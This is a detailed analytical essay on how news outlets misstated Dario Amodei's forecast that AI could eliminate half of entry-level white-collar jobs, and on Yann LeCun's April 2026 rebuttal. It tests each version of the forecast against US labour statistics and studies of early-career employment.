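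All four reports about LeCun in the table omit the unemployment figure. That is a smaller fault than misstating it, and the reporters may not have seen it. Neither the caption nor the published excerpts from the Fox interview include the figure, so a reporter who worked only from the X post would have missed it. OfficeChai and the Miami Herald both referred to Axios and kept the figure. Business Today fits this explanation less well, because it repeats Amodei's complaint about "sugar-coating", which comes from the Axios column. The 10 to 20 percent figure appears one bullet point above that complaint, so the writer either skipped it or used someone else's summary.

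MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East doesn't mention that Amodei had forecast a rate of unemployment, but it quotes LeCun as saying that technological progress "never causes long-term mass unemployment". LeCun therefore appears to deny something that nobody in the article quite asserts.

### Looser wordings from 2025

Newsrooms had been wording the forecast loosely since the week it appeared. The longer headline of CNN's video *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses* said that AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs". CNN's articles about the same interview, one by Duffy and a takeaways piece that the Colorado broadcaster KRDO republished, kept the figure of half, though the takeaways piece said only that the rise in unemployment would come "in the near future".

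CNN's Nightcap newsletter gave yet another time frame. Its 30 May edition, CNN (2025), says that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs "sometime soon", then adds, "Maybe in the next couple of years, he said." When Amodei mentioned a couple of years to Axios, he was talking about the shift to automation, not the loss of half the jobs. The newsletter is a sceptical column that compares him to a soda executive who announces that soda will ruin the world economy, and the offhand "sometime soon" suits that joke. Because the newsletter omits the later part of Amodei's range, a reader might think the forecast had failed by the middle of 2027, when it would still have almost three years left.

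The headline of Shein (2025), published by the technology site eWeek on 29 May, dropped the forecast's uncertainty just as early: "AI Will Soon Take Nearly Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs". "Will" replaces "could", "soon" replaces one to five years, and "nearly half" appears almost eleven months before Business Today's "nearly 50%".

Most of the early versions were about entry-level work, but at least one headline from the first two days was not. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic CEO warns AI will destroy half of all white collar jobs* (2025) is dated 29 May. The article is probably a repost from Mashable, an American technology and culture site, because it refers to Mashable's coverage of another report that week as its own. Its second paragraph includes the "could" and the limit to entry-level work, which the headline omits.

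Two months later, the body of an article also dropped the limit to entry-level work. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), published in Fortune on 1 August, described Amodei as "famously predicting it would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs". "Would" is "will" in reported speech, so the sentence drops the uncertainty too, and nothing later in the article corrects either omission. A note at the end says that Fortune used generative AI to help with a first draft and that an editor verified the accuracy of the information. The editor missed the omission of "entry-level", whether it was made by software or a person.

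The word "famously" may be part of the explanation, because a writer who thinks of a prediction as famous may see no need to look it up. Ma used the word too, in an August 2026 sentence that also left out "entry-level".

The accuracy of Fortune's wording varied, however, rather than steadily declining. Morris included all the main parts of the forecast in May 2025, and Lichtenberg left out two of them that August. In May 2026 Angelo named the right group again but wrote "will", and in July Fortune restated the forecast in full, with its source and date. Accuracy seems to have depended on whether the writer went back to Axios, not on how much time had passed.

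These older versions only partly explain what happened in April 2026. Deleting "entry-level" from the Axios sentence changes the forecast to half of all white-collar jobs, and deleting "half of" changes it to all the entry-level ones. But "half of all tech jobs" requires adding the word "tech", which appears in neither the Axios sentence nor the other 2025 versions. A year of loose wording may have made the addition harder to notice, since editors had by then seen "half of all" some kind of job next to Amodei's name many times.

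### Short headlines and fuller versions lower down

A headline can be short and still keep the forecast's qualifiers, although editors often defend loose headlines by saying they have to be short. The Fortune headline on Morris's article kept "could", "half", "entry-level" and "white-collar" in 12 words. The Creative Collaboration headline dropped the uncertainty and the limit to entry-level jobs, but was only 15 characters shorter. The CNN headline that doubled the forecast has 19 words, nine of which identify who told whom. Under a strict length limit, the safest choice is to leave the number out, as the same video's short title does. That title mentions only a warning of "potential future job losses", which is accurate.

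The defence doesn't apply to the tech-jobs version, because none of the four headlines about LeCun contains it. Three contain no figure, and Career Ahead's gives the 50 percent figure but doesn't specify a kind of job. The tech-jobs version appears only in the articles' text, where there was plenty of room. Replacing "tech" with "entry-level white-collar" would have added one word to Business Today's 29-word opening sentence. A 35-word sentence in the Miami Herald includes the share, the group, the "could", the five-year limit, the unemployment range and the name of the outlet Amodei spoke to.

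It is more reasonable to argue that some articles give a fuller version lower down. This holds fairly well for Creative Collaboration, which gives the correct claim almost at once and names Axios as the source. But of the three outlets that printed the tech-jobs version, only Business Today also gives the correct one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East follows its opening with the caption, which repeats the error in quotation marks, and Career Ahead never returns to the wording.

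Even Business Today presents the correct sentence as further background and does not correct its opening claim. People who summarise an article for another site also tend to take the claim from its opening. If Career Ahead did draw on Business Today, it took the opening claim, since its article includes "tech jobs" but not "entry-level".

Business Today and Career Ahead attribute the claim about half of all tech jobs to Amodei, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East prints it as something he told Fox News. None of them mentions a caption. Their best defence is that they were reporting on LeCun and had to say what he was answering. If the post above the clip said "tech jobs", that would justify writing that LeCun had responded to a post about half of all tech jobs, but not attributing the claim to Amodei. They could also have left out the figure, as Telecomlive did, since the replies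 they quote from LeCun don't dispute any particular percentage.

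## What each wording would mean in jobs and unemployment

If the United States lost all its computer jobs and none of the workers found other work, unemployment would be about 8 percent. The May 2025 forecast was 10 to 20 percent. The tech-jobs version, in which only half of those jobs disappear, is therefore a much milder prediction about the economy, although it sounds just as drastic and includes senior staff.

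### Working back from the unemployment rate

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. For unemployment to reach a forecast rate, the number of unemployed people has to rise by this amount:

extra unemployed = (forecast rate − current rate) × labour force

In March 2026, the month before LeCun's post, the American labour force was about 170 million and the unemployment rate was 4.3 percent. Reaching 10 percent would take another 5.7 percent of 170 million, or about 9.7 million more unemployed people. Reaching 20 percent would take about 26.7 million more. Suppose that all the newly unemployed came from one group of workers, that half the group lost their jobs, and that nobody found other work or stopped looking. The group would need about 19.4 million workers for unemployment to reach 10 percent, and about 53.4 million for it to reach 20 percent.

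Using exact inputs barely changes these results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs report, gives a labour force of 170,087,000 for March, with 7,239,000 people unemployed. With those figures, the number of extra unemployed people is 9.8 or 26.8 million, and the size of the group is 19.5 or 53.6 million.

### Tech workers and office workers

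No count of American tech workers comes close to 19.5 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts employment in computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers and statisticians, at 6,386,000. CompTIA, which sells training and certificates in information technology, puts employment in tech occupations across all industries at 5.9 million, according to Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026). Data USA's *Computer, engineering, & science occupations* counts 11,533,249 people in 2024, but it includes civil engineers and chemists, whom few people would call tech workers. "Tech jobs" could also mean every job at a technology company, including receptionists. None of the reports that used the phrase defined it.

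White-collar jobs are harder to count because the official categories don't match the term. The bureau's group of management, professional and related occupations has 70.7 million workers. It includes nurses and teachers but leaves out clerks. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, use a far narrower definition in a November 2026 report. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) includes a chart from that report showing white-collar employment of about 31.9 million.

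Entry-level jobs can be estimated only through a stand-in, such as age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records, reports that workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of its sample. In November 2022, about 57 percent of that age group worked in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. If the same proportions held for all 162.8 million employed Americans, at most 9.3 million would be workers of that age in those occupations. This estimate leaves out older people starting a career, so the number of entry-level white-collar jobs may well be higher.

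The table shows how the March 2026 unemployment rate would change if half the jobs in each group disappeared, again assuming that nobody finds other work or stops looking.

| Group that loses half its jobs | Size of group | Jobs lost | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech occupations, CompTIA's count in Georgia CEO | 5.9 million | 3.0 million | 6.0% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 6.4 million | 3.2 million | 6.1% |
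| Computer, engineering and science occupations, Data USA | 11.5 million | 5.8 million | 7.6% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, estimated from Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 9.3 million | 4.6 million | 7.0% |
| All white-collar jobs, narrow count in Irwin and Brown | 31.9 million | 16.0 million | 13.6% |
| All management, professional and related jobs, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 70.7 million | 35.4 million | 25.1% |

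The tech-jobs version doesn't reach 10 percent unemployment on any of the three counts. All the reports that used this version left out Amodei's unemployment figure, which would have contradicted it. The last two rows show another loose wording, half of all white-collar jobs, which Fortune printed in August 2025. It overstates the losses about as badly as the tech-jobs version understates them.

The figures at the bottom of Amodei's own forecast range could be consistent with each other. An entry-level group of 19.5 million would be 28 percent of management, professional and related workers, but the total should also include clerks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* puts office and administrative support at 11.4 percent of employment. That is about 17.8 million jobs, since the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages*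 (2026) equates 4.1 percent with 6.4 million. Entry-level posts would then have to be 22 percent of the total, which is believable if "entry-level" covers junior office staff of any age.

To reach 20 percent unemployment, the top of the range, entry-level posts would have to make up about 60 percent of all white-collar jobs, clerks included. Most office workers aren't beginners, so losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs almost certainly couldn't produce 20 percent unemployment alone. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, which supports reading the job losses and the unemployment figure as two separate predictions. CNN's wording, which made the job losses the cause of the unemployment, is much harder to defend.

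In September, Jassem (2026) reported in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that Anthropic had outlined three levels of AI disruption to the American job market. The headline gives a period of four years. Anthropic's figure of one in five white-collar jobs equals half of the entry-level ones if 40 percent of white-collar jobs are entry-level, so the two claims may be closer than "half" and "one in five" suggest. A reader can't tell without knowing how Anthropic counts either group.

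### What the sum leaves out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* indicates that it is extreme to assume nobody finds other work. If two-thirds of the people in the example found jobs, three times as many would have to lose theirs to produce the same unemployment rate. That would be about 59 million people for 10 percent unemployment and 161 million for 20 percent, and the latter is nearly everyone in the country who has a job. Past rates of re-employment may be a poor guide, however, because those workers had years of experience and were looking in an ordinary labour market, whereas Amodei expects AI to take related jobs at the same time.

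People who give up looking also hold the rate down, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, apart from those on temporary layoff. If half of the extra 9.8 million stopped looking, the official rate would be 7.3 percent instead of 10, though just as many people would be out of work. In March 2026, 6.0 million Americans already wanted a job but were outside the labour force. Another 4.5 million worked part time because they couldn't get full-time hours, and the bureau counts them as employed. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café as employed.

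The sum also leaves out the further jobs lost when laid-off workers spend less, which would push the unemployment rate up. It doesn't count any new jobs that AI creates or any change in the labour force by 2030. The results are useful for comparing the versions but would make a poor forecast.

### Unemployment so far

The overall unemployment rate tests only the unemployment figure in the May 2025 forecast. It is a bad test of the tech-jobs version, which has no such figure. If half of all computer jobs disappeared, the rate could still be 6 percent, which an ordinary recession can also produce.

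Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a July 2026 essay on X that he had found no significant impact so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports his evidence. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age who had jobs was close to its highest in decades. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs.

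McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct Claude and catch its mistakes. He also found that people who know a field well succeed with Claude more often, which would be odd if it simply replaced them.

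Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei has described, McCrory's comparison should already show a difference. That argument is fair for layoffs but weaker for people who were never hired. Government surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one belongs to neither of McCrory's groups. Such graduates should still appear among the unemployed who have never worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 714,000 of these new entrants in March 2026, down slightly from 743,000 a year earlier. Graduates who once had a summer job fall into a different category, which had grown a little, but none of these figures looks like the start of a rise to 10 percent unemployment.

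McCrory reported that hiring of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had softened over the past year. But he also wrote, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. That prediction only runs to July 2027, almost three years before the last date in Amodei's forecast. He accepted that AI able to automate innovation could have much more dramatic effects, though he doesn't expect that soon.

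By early December 2026, eighteen months of the forecast's period had passed and nearly forty-two remained. Unemployment did not reach 10 percent within the first year, so the fastest outcome in the range has not happened, but the forecast as a whole can still come true. From June 2026, reaching 10 percent by May 2030 would take about 210,000 more unemployed people a month on average, and reaching 20 percent would take about 570,000. A steady rise of 210,000 a month would be obvious within a year.

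### Young workers in exposed jobs

Data on the employment and hiring of early-career workers come closest to testing the main part of the forecast. The best-known evidence is the Stanford study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

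Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had kept pace with the others, it would be at 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

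Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The gap among the young barely changed when the economists removed computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they removed technology firms. Both results fit Amodei's choice of group better than the tech-jobs version, because the damage is concentrated among beginners and extends well beyond technology.

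The gap also opened the way the Axios writers expected, with companies first ceasing to hire. Young people left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs, so the gap came from hiring. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude mostly to do a task outright, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to help them work.

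Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive and don't establish a cause, so AI may not account for the whole 19 percent. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because exposed jobs tend to need a degree and the pandemic disrupted schools and universities. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed groups, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. Once the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only marginally significant. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. The 9-point estimate is better if education separately explains the gap, but not if a degree is the reason these workers are exposed.

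The timing is another reason for doubt, because exposed occupations had begun to fall back from a pandemic boom before ChatGPT existed. Their position relative to other occupations fell by about 30 percentage points from its mid-2020 peak. About 13 of those points only undid the boom, returning exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 level in late 2022. The other 17 took them below that level, so the fall was more than a simple return to normal.

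The sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree much more closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points, although the survey's margin of error there is wide. The finding is therefore better supported for these industries, which employ many of the people Amodei was talking about, than for the economy as a whole.

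The 11 percent fall is the nearest equivalent to a share of jobs lost, and it began two and a half years before the forecast. The shortfall against less exposed jobs grew by four points in the eleven months after July 2025. At that pace it would be about 36 percent in May 2030, which would be very serious but still short of the half that Amodei forecast. The shortfall would have to grow faster for the forecast to come true. Amodei expects AI's effects to speed up, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no predictions, so this projection can't show whether he is right.

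### Missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US studied white-collar jobs at every level. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers extended the growth of 2005 to 2019 and projected about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million that exist. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the projected total, and most of it is jobs that were never added. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote, because employers never hired them.

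The 1.5 million figure depends on which years are used to draw the trend. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may account for part of the gap. Even if AI caused the whole gap and every missing worker were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.9 percentage points.

Their figures on job advertisements are closer to Amodei's claim because they separate out entry-level jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. In the wider economy, it had hardly changed. The drop in AI-using industries is consistent with the direction of Amodei's forecast, but it is far smaller than the half in his forecast.

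More recent news points the other way. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported on 1 December that the job openings rate was 4.6 percent in October, the highest since May 2024. Finance and professional services, which Axios called vulnerable to AI, led the increase. But the hiring rate held steady, and openings help workers only once they are filled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. The overall openings rate also doesn't separate junior jobs from senior ones, so it can't show whether graduates are benefiting.

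### Employment in technology

Testing the tech-jobs version requires a count of tech workers at all levels, which has changed little so far. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell by 116,000, or 1.8 percent, from 6,502,000 to 6,386,000 between the two most recent years in the Bureau of Labor Statistics table, apparently 2024 and 2025. Losing half of these jobs would mean a loss of about 3.2 million.

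CompTIA's figures for May 2026, reported by Georgia CEO, were better still. Tech employment rose by 69,000 that month, and unemployment among tech workers fell from 3.5 to 3.1 percent, well below the national rate. But one month's job gain is weak evidence, because CompTIA's number probably comes from the government's household survey, in which even total employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month for the change to be statistically significant.

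These numbers provide almost no evidence about the May 2025 forecast, though someone who knew only the tech-jobs version could conclude from them that Amodei was badly wrong. Tech employment could stay level while companies kept experienced programmers and stopped hiring beginners, and the number of new paralegals and junior accountants could halve without affecting tech employment at all.

### Amodei's May 2026 remarks

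Job losses also need not lead to unemployment if work becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. Amodei made this argument himself on 5 May 2026, two and a half weeks after LeCun's post, at an Anthropic event on financial services in New York, where he shared the stage with JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). Amodei returned to the Jevons paradox, which his January essay had illustrated with farming, and said that the 10 percent of a job left after automation "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do".

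He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. In an office, the slowest part would be whatever AI still can't do, so the people who do it would become more valuable.

Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If each lawyer does ten times as much work, clients must want ten times as much to keep the same number of lawyers busy. If they want only three times as much, seven in ten lawyers will have no work. Demand for some services might grow tenfold as prices fall, but demand for tax returns is unlikely to.

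Amodei added a condition about speed. "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies," he said, and a system under unusual strain may produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". Customers need time to find uses for cheaper services, and workers need time to retrain. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive in three years and demand takes fifteen years to catch up, many lawyers will be out of work in the meantime, even if the profession ends up larger than before. The May 2025 forecast covers only five years, so it could be right even if the optimists are right about the long run.

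He also said that companies can either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have. Lichtenberg adds that growing demand for legal services might make a firm's partners richer but still leave no document review for first-year associates. Total employment in law would then hold up and unemployment might stay low, but the forecast about entry-level jobs could still come true.

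## Which version LeCun was answering

None of LeCun's known posts from 18 to 20 April 2026 contains a percentage or singles out tech or entry-level jobs, so neither a figure nor a job category identifies which version of Amodei's forecast he was answering. His arguments, and his comments about Amodei in June 2025 and May 2026, are better evidence.

### The posts in order

The first post went up on 18 April, and Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun's Labor Market Warning* (2026) covered it by 9:07 that evening. After calling Amodei wrong and ignorant of the subject, LeCun wrote, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", as Business Today quotes it. The others he named are Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. He told people to listen to economists who had spent their careers on the question. Business Today leaves out the economists'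 names, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists five: Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

An X user then told LeCun that the clip was six months old. He replied, "It's still wrong, destructive, and dangerous." Business Today had published the reply by early afternoon on 19 April, Indian time.

The magazine quotes several more replies without dating them. One user brought up the economist Paul Krugman, who once predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. LeCun answered that one laureate's mistake about one thing doesn't make all economists wrong. His longest answer was to a user who argued that AI was different because it could replace human agency. LeCun wrote that technology has always made people more productive and has gradually displaced or eliminated some professions. "Yet this has never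 caused long-term mass unemployment," he wrote. He added that people like Amodei are wrong to present AI as qualitatively different from earlier revolutions.

He also wrote that a tech chief executive knows about as much labour economics as the head of a Formula 1 team knows thermodynamics. He called AI "a good scapegoat" for the recent wave of layoffs and thought uncertainty about international trade was probably a much bigger cause. He repeated that technological progress causes "temporary shifts in some jobs" but never long-term mass unemployment.

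LeCun posted about Hinton on 20 April, just after noon according to the time stamp on X. He named the same five economists and told people not to listen to AI scientists about labour economics, and "even less to AI CEOs" (LeCun, 2026). This was slightly harsher than his advice two days earlier, which had treated scientists and chief executives alike.

These posts come closest to naming a group of workers with "some professions" and "some jobs". Their only indication of quantity is the word "mass".

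### Three possible targets

The caption is the obvious candidate, because LeCun was commenting on a particular X post and the caption probably appeared above the clip in it. A claim that jobs "will be completely wiped out" is also easier to call wrong than a claim that they "could" be. But LeCun never repeated the caption's wording, and his argument fits it badly. Losing half of all tech jobs would leave American unemployment at about 6 percent even if none of the workers found other work, and few people would call that mass unemployment. LeCun may not have worked this out, though, and the caption also mentions lawyers, consultants and finance professionals, which makes the losses sound larger.

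LeCun also included himself among the people to ignore, which would be odd if he had been thinking mainly about tech jobs. He had spent twelve years at Meta and now chairs an AI company, so he knows more than most economists about what programmers do and which parts of their work AI models can automate.

The May 2025 forecast fits LeCun's argument better, because it includes unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. At the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, Jensen Huang was asked about Amodei's prediction for entry-level office jobs and said he "pretty much disagree[d] with almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim* adds that LeCun echoed Huang's remarks. LeCun was therefore already disagreeing with Amodei ten months before the "tech jobs" caption appeared in the press.

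The June 2025 quarrel was less clearly about employment. Business Today quotes Huang's three complaints, that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that "everyone will lose their jobs". The last complaint exaggerates Amodei's forecast, which was about half of entry-level office workers, more than the caption does. The Decoder doesn't report which complaint LeCun took up, but his other remarks from that month suggest it was the one about who should build AI. A user on Threads, a social network owned by Meta, had asked him whether Amodei was a doomer, a hyper or both. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes his answer, which doesn't mention jobs. LeCun called Amodei a doomer who nevertheless keeps working on AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most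 intellectual work. He concluded that Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex", and was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

Another weakness of this candidate is that the unemployment figure does not appear in the caption or in what has been published of the clip. If LeCun was answering that figure in April 2026, he was probably doing so from memory.

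The third candidate is the general idea that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. LeCun named this idea himself, attributed it to Amodei and rejected it. This reading also fits his first post, which accuses Amodei of not understanding "technological revolutions" and doesn't mention any forecast. It fits his reply about the old clip too. The age of a forecast with a deadline matters because each month brings the deadline closer, but the age of the 2025 clip wouldn't matter if the mistake is to think AI is a new kind of thing.

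However, LeCun spelled out the idea only after another user had raised it. The published Fox excerpts also contain no comparison with earlier machines. Amodei makes that comparison at length in his January essay, which LeCun didn't mention in any of the quoted posts.

The caption and clip probably provoked LeCun's first post, but when people pressed him, he argued against the general idea. His argument would also count against part of Amodei's forecast, though there is no sign that he had its wording in mind.

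### The argument from expertise

LeCun's argument about expertise would apply to any version of the forecast. If AI executives know nothing about labour markets, they know nothing about tech jobs, entry-level jobs or the unemployment rate. But the argument can't show that any version is false, because people without training in economics are sometimes right about the economy. It is a reason to give Amodei's opinion little weight, but not a reason to believe that "Dario is wrong".

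LeCun's rule also applies to him, as he admits. By that rule, readers shouldn't take his word that technology never causes lasting mass unemployment, but should check whether the economists agree.

The Formula 1 comparison is stronger than it first looks, but it only partly supports him. The head of a racing team may be a poor physicist and still know better than any physicist how fast next year's car will go. Amodei's forecast combines a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about how employers and workers will respond. Economists are the right people to ask about the second claim, but they have no special knowledge of what the models will be able to do in 2028, and most would presumably ask someone like Amodei or LeCun.

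In the May 2026 interview, LeCun also told Axios "Don't listen to CEOs", arguing that they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* notes that his own company, AMI Labs, builds systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in today's models. He therefore has an interest in people believing in those limits. In 2025, Amodei had proposed to Axios that the government take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from each use of their models, though he said this was "not in my economic interest".

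### Whether the unemployment would last

The argument from history does give a reason to think Amodei is wrong. The argument is that earlier technologies eliminated professions without causing long-term mass unemployment, and that AI, as a technology of the same kind, won't cause it either. Much of what Amodei predicted is still compatible with this. LeCun accepts that professions disappear, so he could be right even if half of all entry-level white-collar jobs went, provided the people who would have held them eventually found other work. He denies that AI will cause lasting high unemployment. The closest claim to that in the May 2025 forecast is the 10 to 20 percent figure, which all four tabulated reports about him left out.

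The forecast doesn't specify how long that unemployment would last. The word "spike" suggests a sharp rise and perhaps a fall afterwards, though it may be the reporters' word. The rest of the column leans towards a temporary crisis. It describes AI optimists who fear "dangerous short-term pain". The Axios writers even concede LeCun's historical point that past technologies destroyed many jobs but created more over the long run, and add that "This could hold true with AI, too." They say AI differs in the speed of the change and the number of industries it would affect at once.

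A "temporary" rise in unemployment can last for years. American unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 and took six years to fall back to 5. A forecast of 10 percent would have been correct, yet nobody cites that recession as evidence against the long-run history of technology. If AI pushed unemployment to 10 percent by 2030 and the labour market then recovered, Amodei's figure and LeCun's account of history would both be correct.

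Amodei, however, seems to have feared something more permanent. In the same column, he worried that "it could become difficult for a substantial part of the population to really contribute", and that democracy would suffer if ordinary people lost the leverage that comes from creating economic value, which a few bad years would hardly cause. In his January essay, he went further and warned of an underclass. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, ties this underclass to people's cognitive ability and not to their industry, so changing jobs would not help them escape it. By June 2026, Amodei was openly discussing lasting job losses. LeCun's argument is therefore a fair answer to Amodei's wider view, but it only partly answers the May 2025 forecast, which does not specify a duration.

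LeCun also told Axios that new technologies have usually taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains. Fifteen years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would be late 2037, more than seven years after Amodei's last date. A slow change gives workers time to move to other work. But job losses could come before the productivity gains, because companies that expect AI to do the work can stop hiring juniors long before anyone can measure a gain in output.

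### Correcting the caption

If the X post had quoted the Axios sentence word for word, LeCun's argument from expertise would be just as strong. His argument from history would be more relevant, because the sentence, unlike the caption, includes an unemployment rate to dispute. It is accurate to say that Amodei never said "tech jobs", but that doesn't answer either of LeCun's arguments.

The correction would matter more for the word "wrong", because a claim that something "could" happen by a deadline is hard to call wrong before that deadline. LeCun could still have said that the chance was negligible, and he probably meant that.

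"Destructive" describes what a claim does to the people who hear it. In May LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. The correct version of the forecast, a threat to half of entry-level office jobs, might be worse for those students than a threat to half of all tech jobs, because it concerns nearly everyone who wants an office job after college and not only the minority who want to work in technology.

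Press reports also differed on what LeCun called destructive. In Axios, he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive", but Angelo's headline about the same interview applies the phrase to chief executives "hyping job loss". Angelo's reading is reasonable, since LeCun mentioned both fears in one sentence and had already called the clip destructive in April. But it makes the interview sound more like a direct continuation of the quarrel with Amodei than it was.

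### The 20 percent in the May interview

According to Axios, LeCun said the idea that AI will erase 20 percent of jobs is "ridiculously stupid". Only the last two words are a direct quote, so the percentage and the word "jobs" are the reporter's paraphrase. Axios doesn't attribute the idea to Amodei or anyone else.

A day or so later, a trade publication for the telecoms and data-centre industry named the prediction LeCun was answering. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) gives Amodei's forecast for entry-level roles as "as many as half", then reports that LeCun called "the 20 per cent job-loss prediction" ridiculously stupid. Capacity was right that the 20 percent referred to jobs, at least in Axios's wording, but the article doesn't explain how half became a fifth within two sentences.

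The number probably comes from the top of Amodei's unemployment range, or from his scenario in which "20% of people don't have jobs", both of which Axios had published a year earlier. If so, someone turned an unemployment rate into a share of jobs destroyed, which is a different measure. Starting from the unemployment rate of March 2026, losing about 16 percent of American jobs would raise unemployment to 20 percent if nobody who lost a job found other work. If everybody found other work, AI could erase 20 percent of jobs without raising unemployment. The interviewer may instead have had some other forecast in mind.

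LeCun's remark makes sense only as a denial of a net loss of jobs. In the same remarks to Axios, he said that some roles will disappear and new ones will emerge, and his April posts accept that whole professions have vanished. By his account, losing a fifth of existing jobs and replacing them over a long enough period would be an ordinary technological revolution.

The interview is good evidence that LeCun rejects the forecast of mass unemployment and the idea that AI is different in kind, since he repeated both points. He said less about beginners. His most relevant comment was his advice to go to college. He expects AI to increase the demand for educated people, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei expects for new graduates. He also predicts that "Everyone is going to be a boss", managing AI agents instead of staff. Amodei could reply that a company whose senior employees each manage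 ten agents may not need the juniors. Axios mentions entry-level workers once, reporting that AI improves their work more than that of top performers, but doesn't attribute this to LeCun. If it is true, employers might hire more beginners because they can do better work, or fewer because each one gets more done.

### Acemoglu and the other economists

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, commented on the subject within days. MIT Stone Center's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026) dates his comments in Business Insider to 22 April and describes them as a response to the claim about entry-level office jobs. That claim was much closer to the May 2025 forecast than the caption was, and he still wasn't persuaded. This is the best evidence that the mistake about tech jobs didn't cause the disagreement.

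His reasons only partly overlap with LeCun's. Kashmir Reader reports that he thinks that such forecasts may underestimate how complex many office roles are, and that technologists often fall into "motivated reasoning" about their own models. The second point supports LeCun's advice not to trust chief executives. The first is about what AI can do, so it would no longer hold if models learned to handle the complex parts. LeCun's argument rests on history and is supposed to hold however good the models get.

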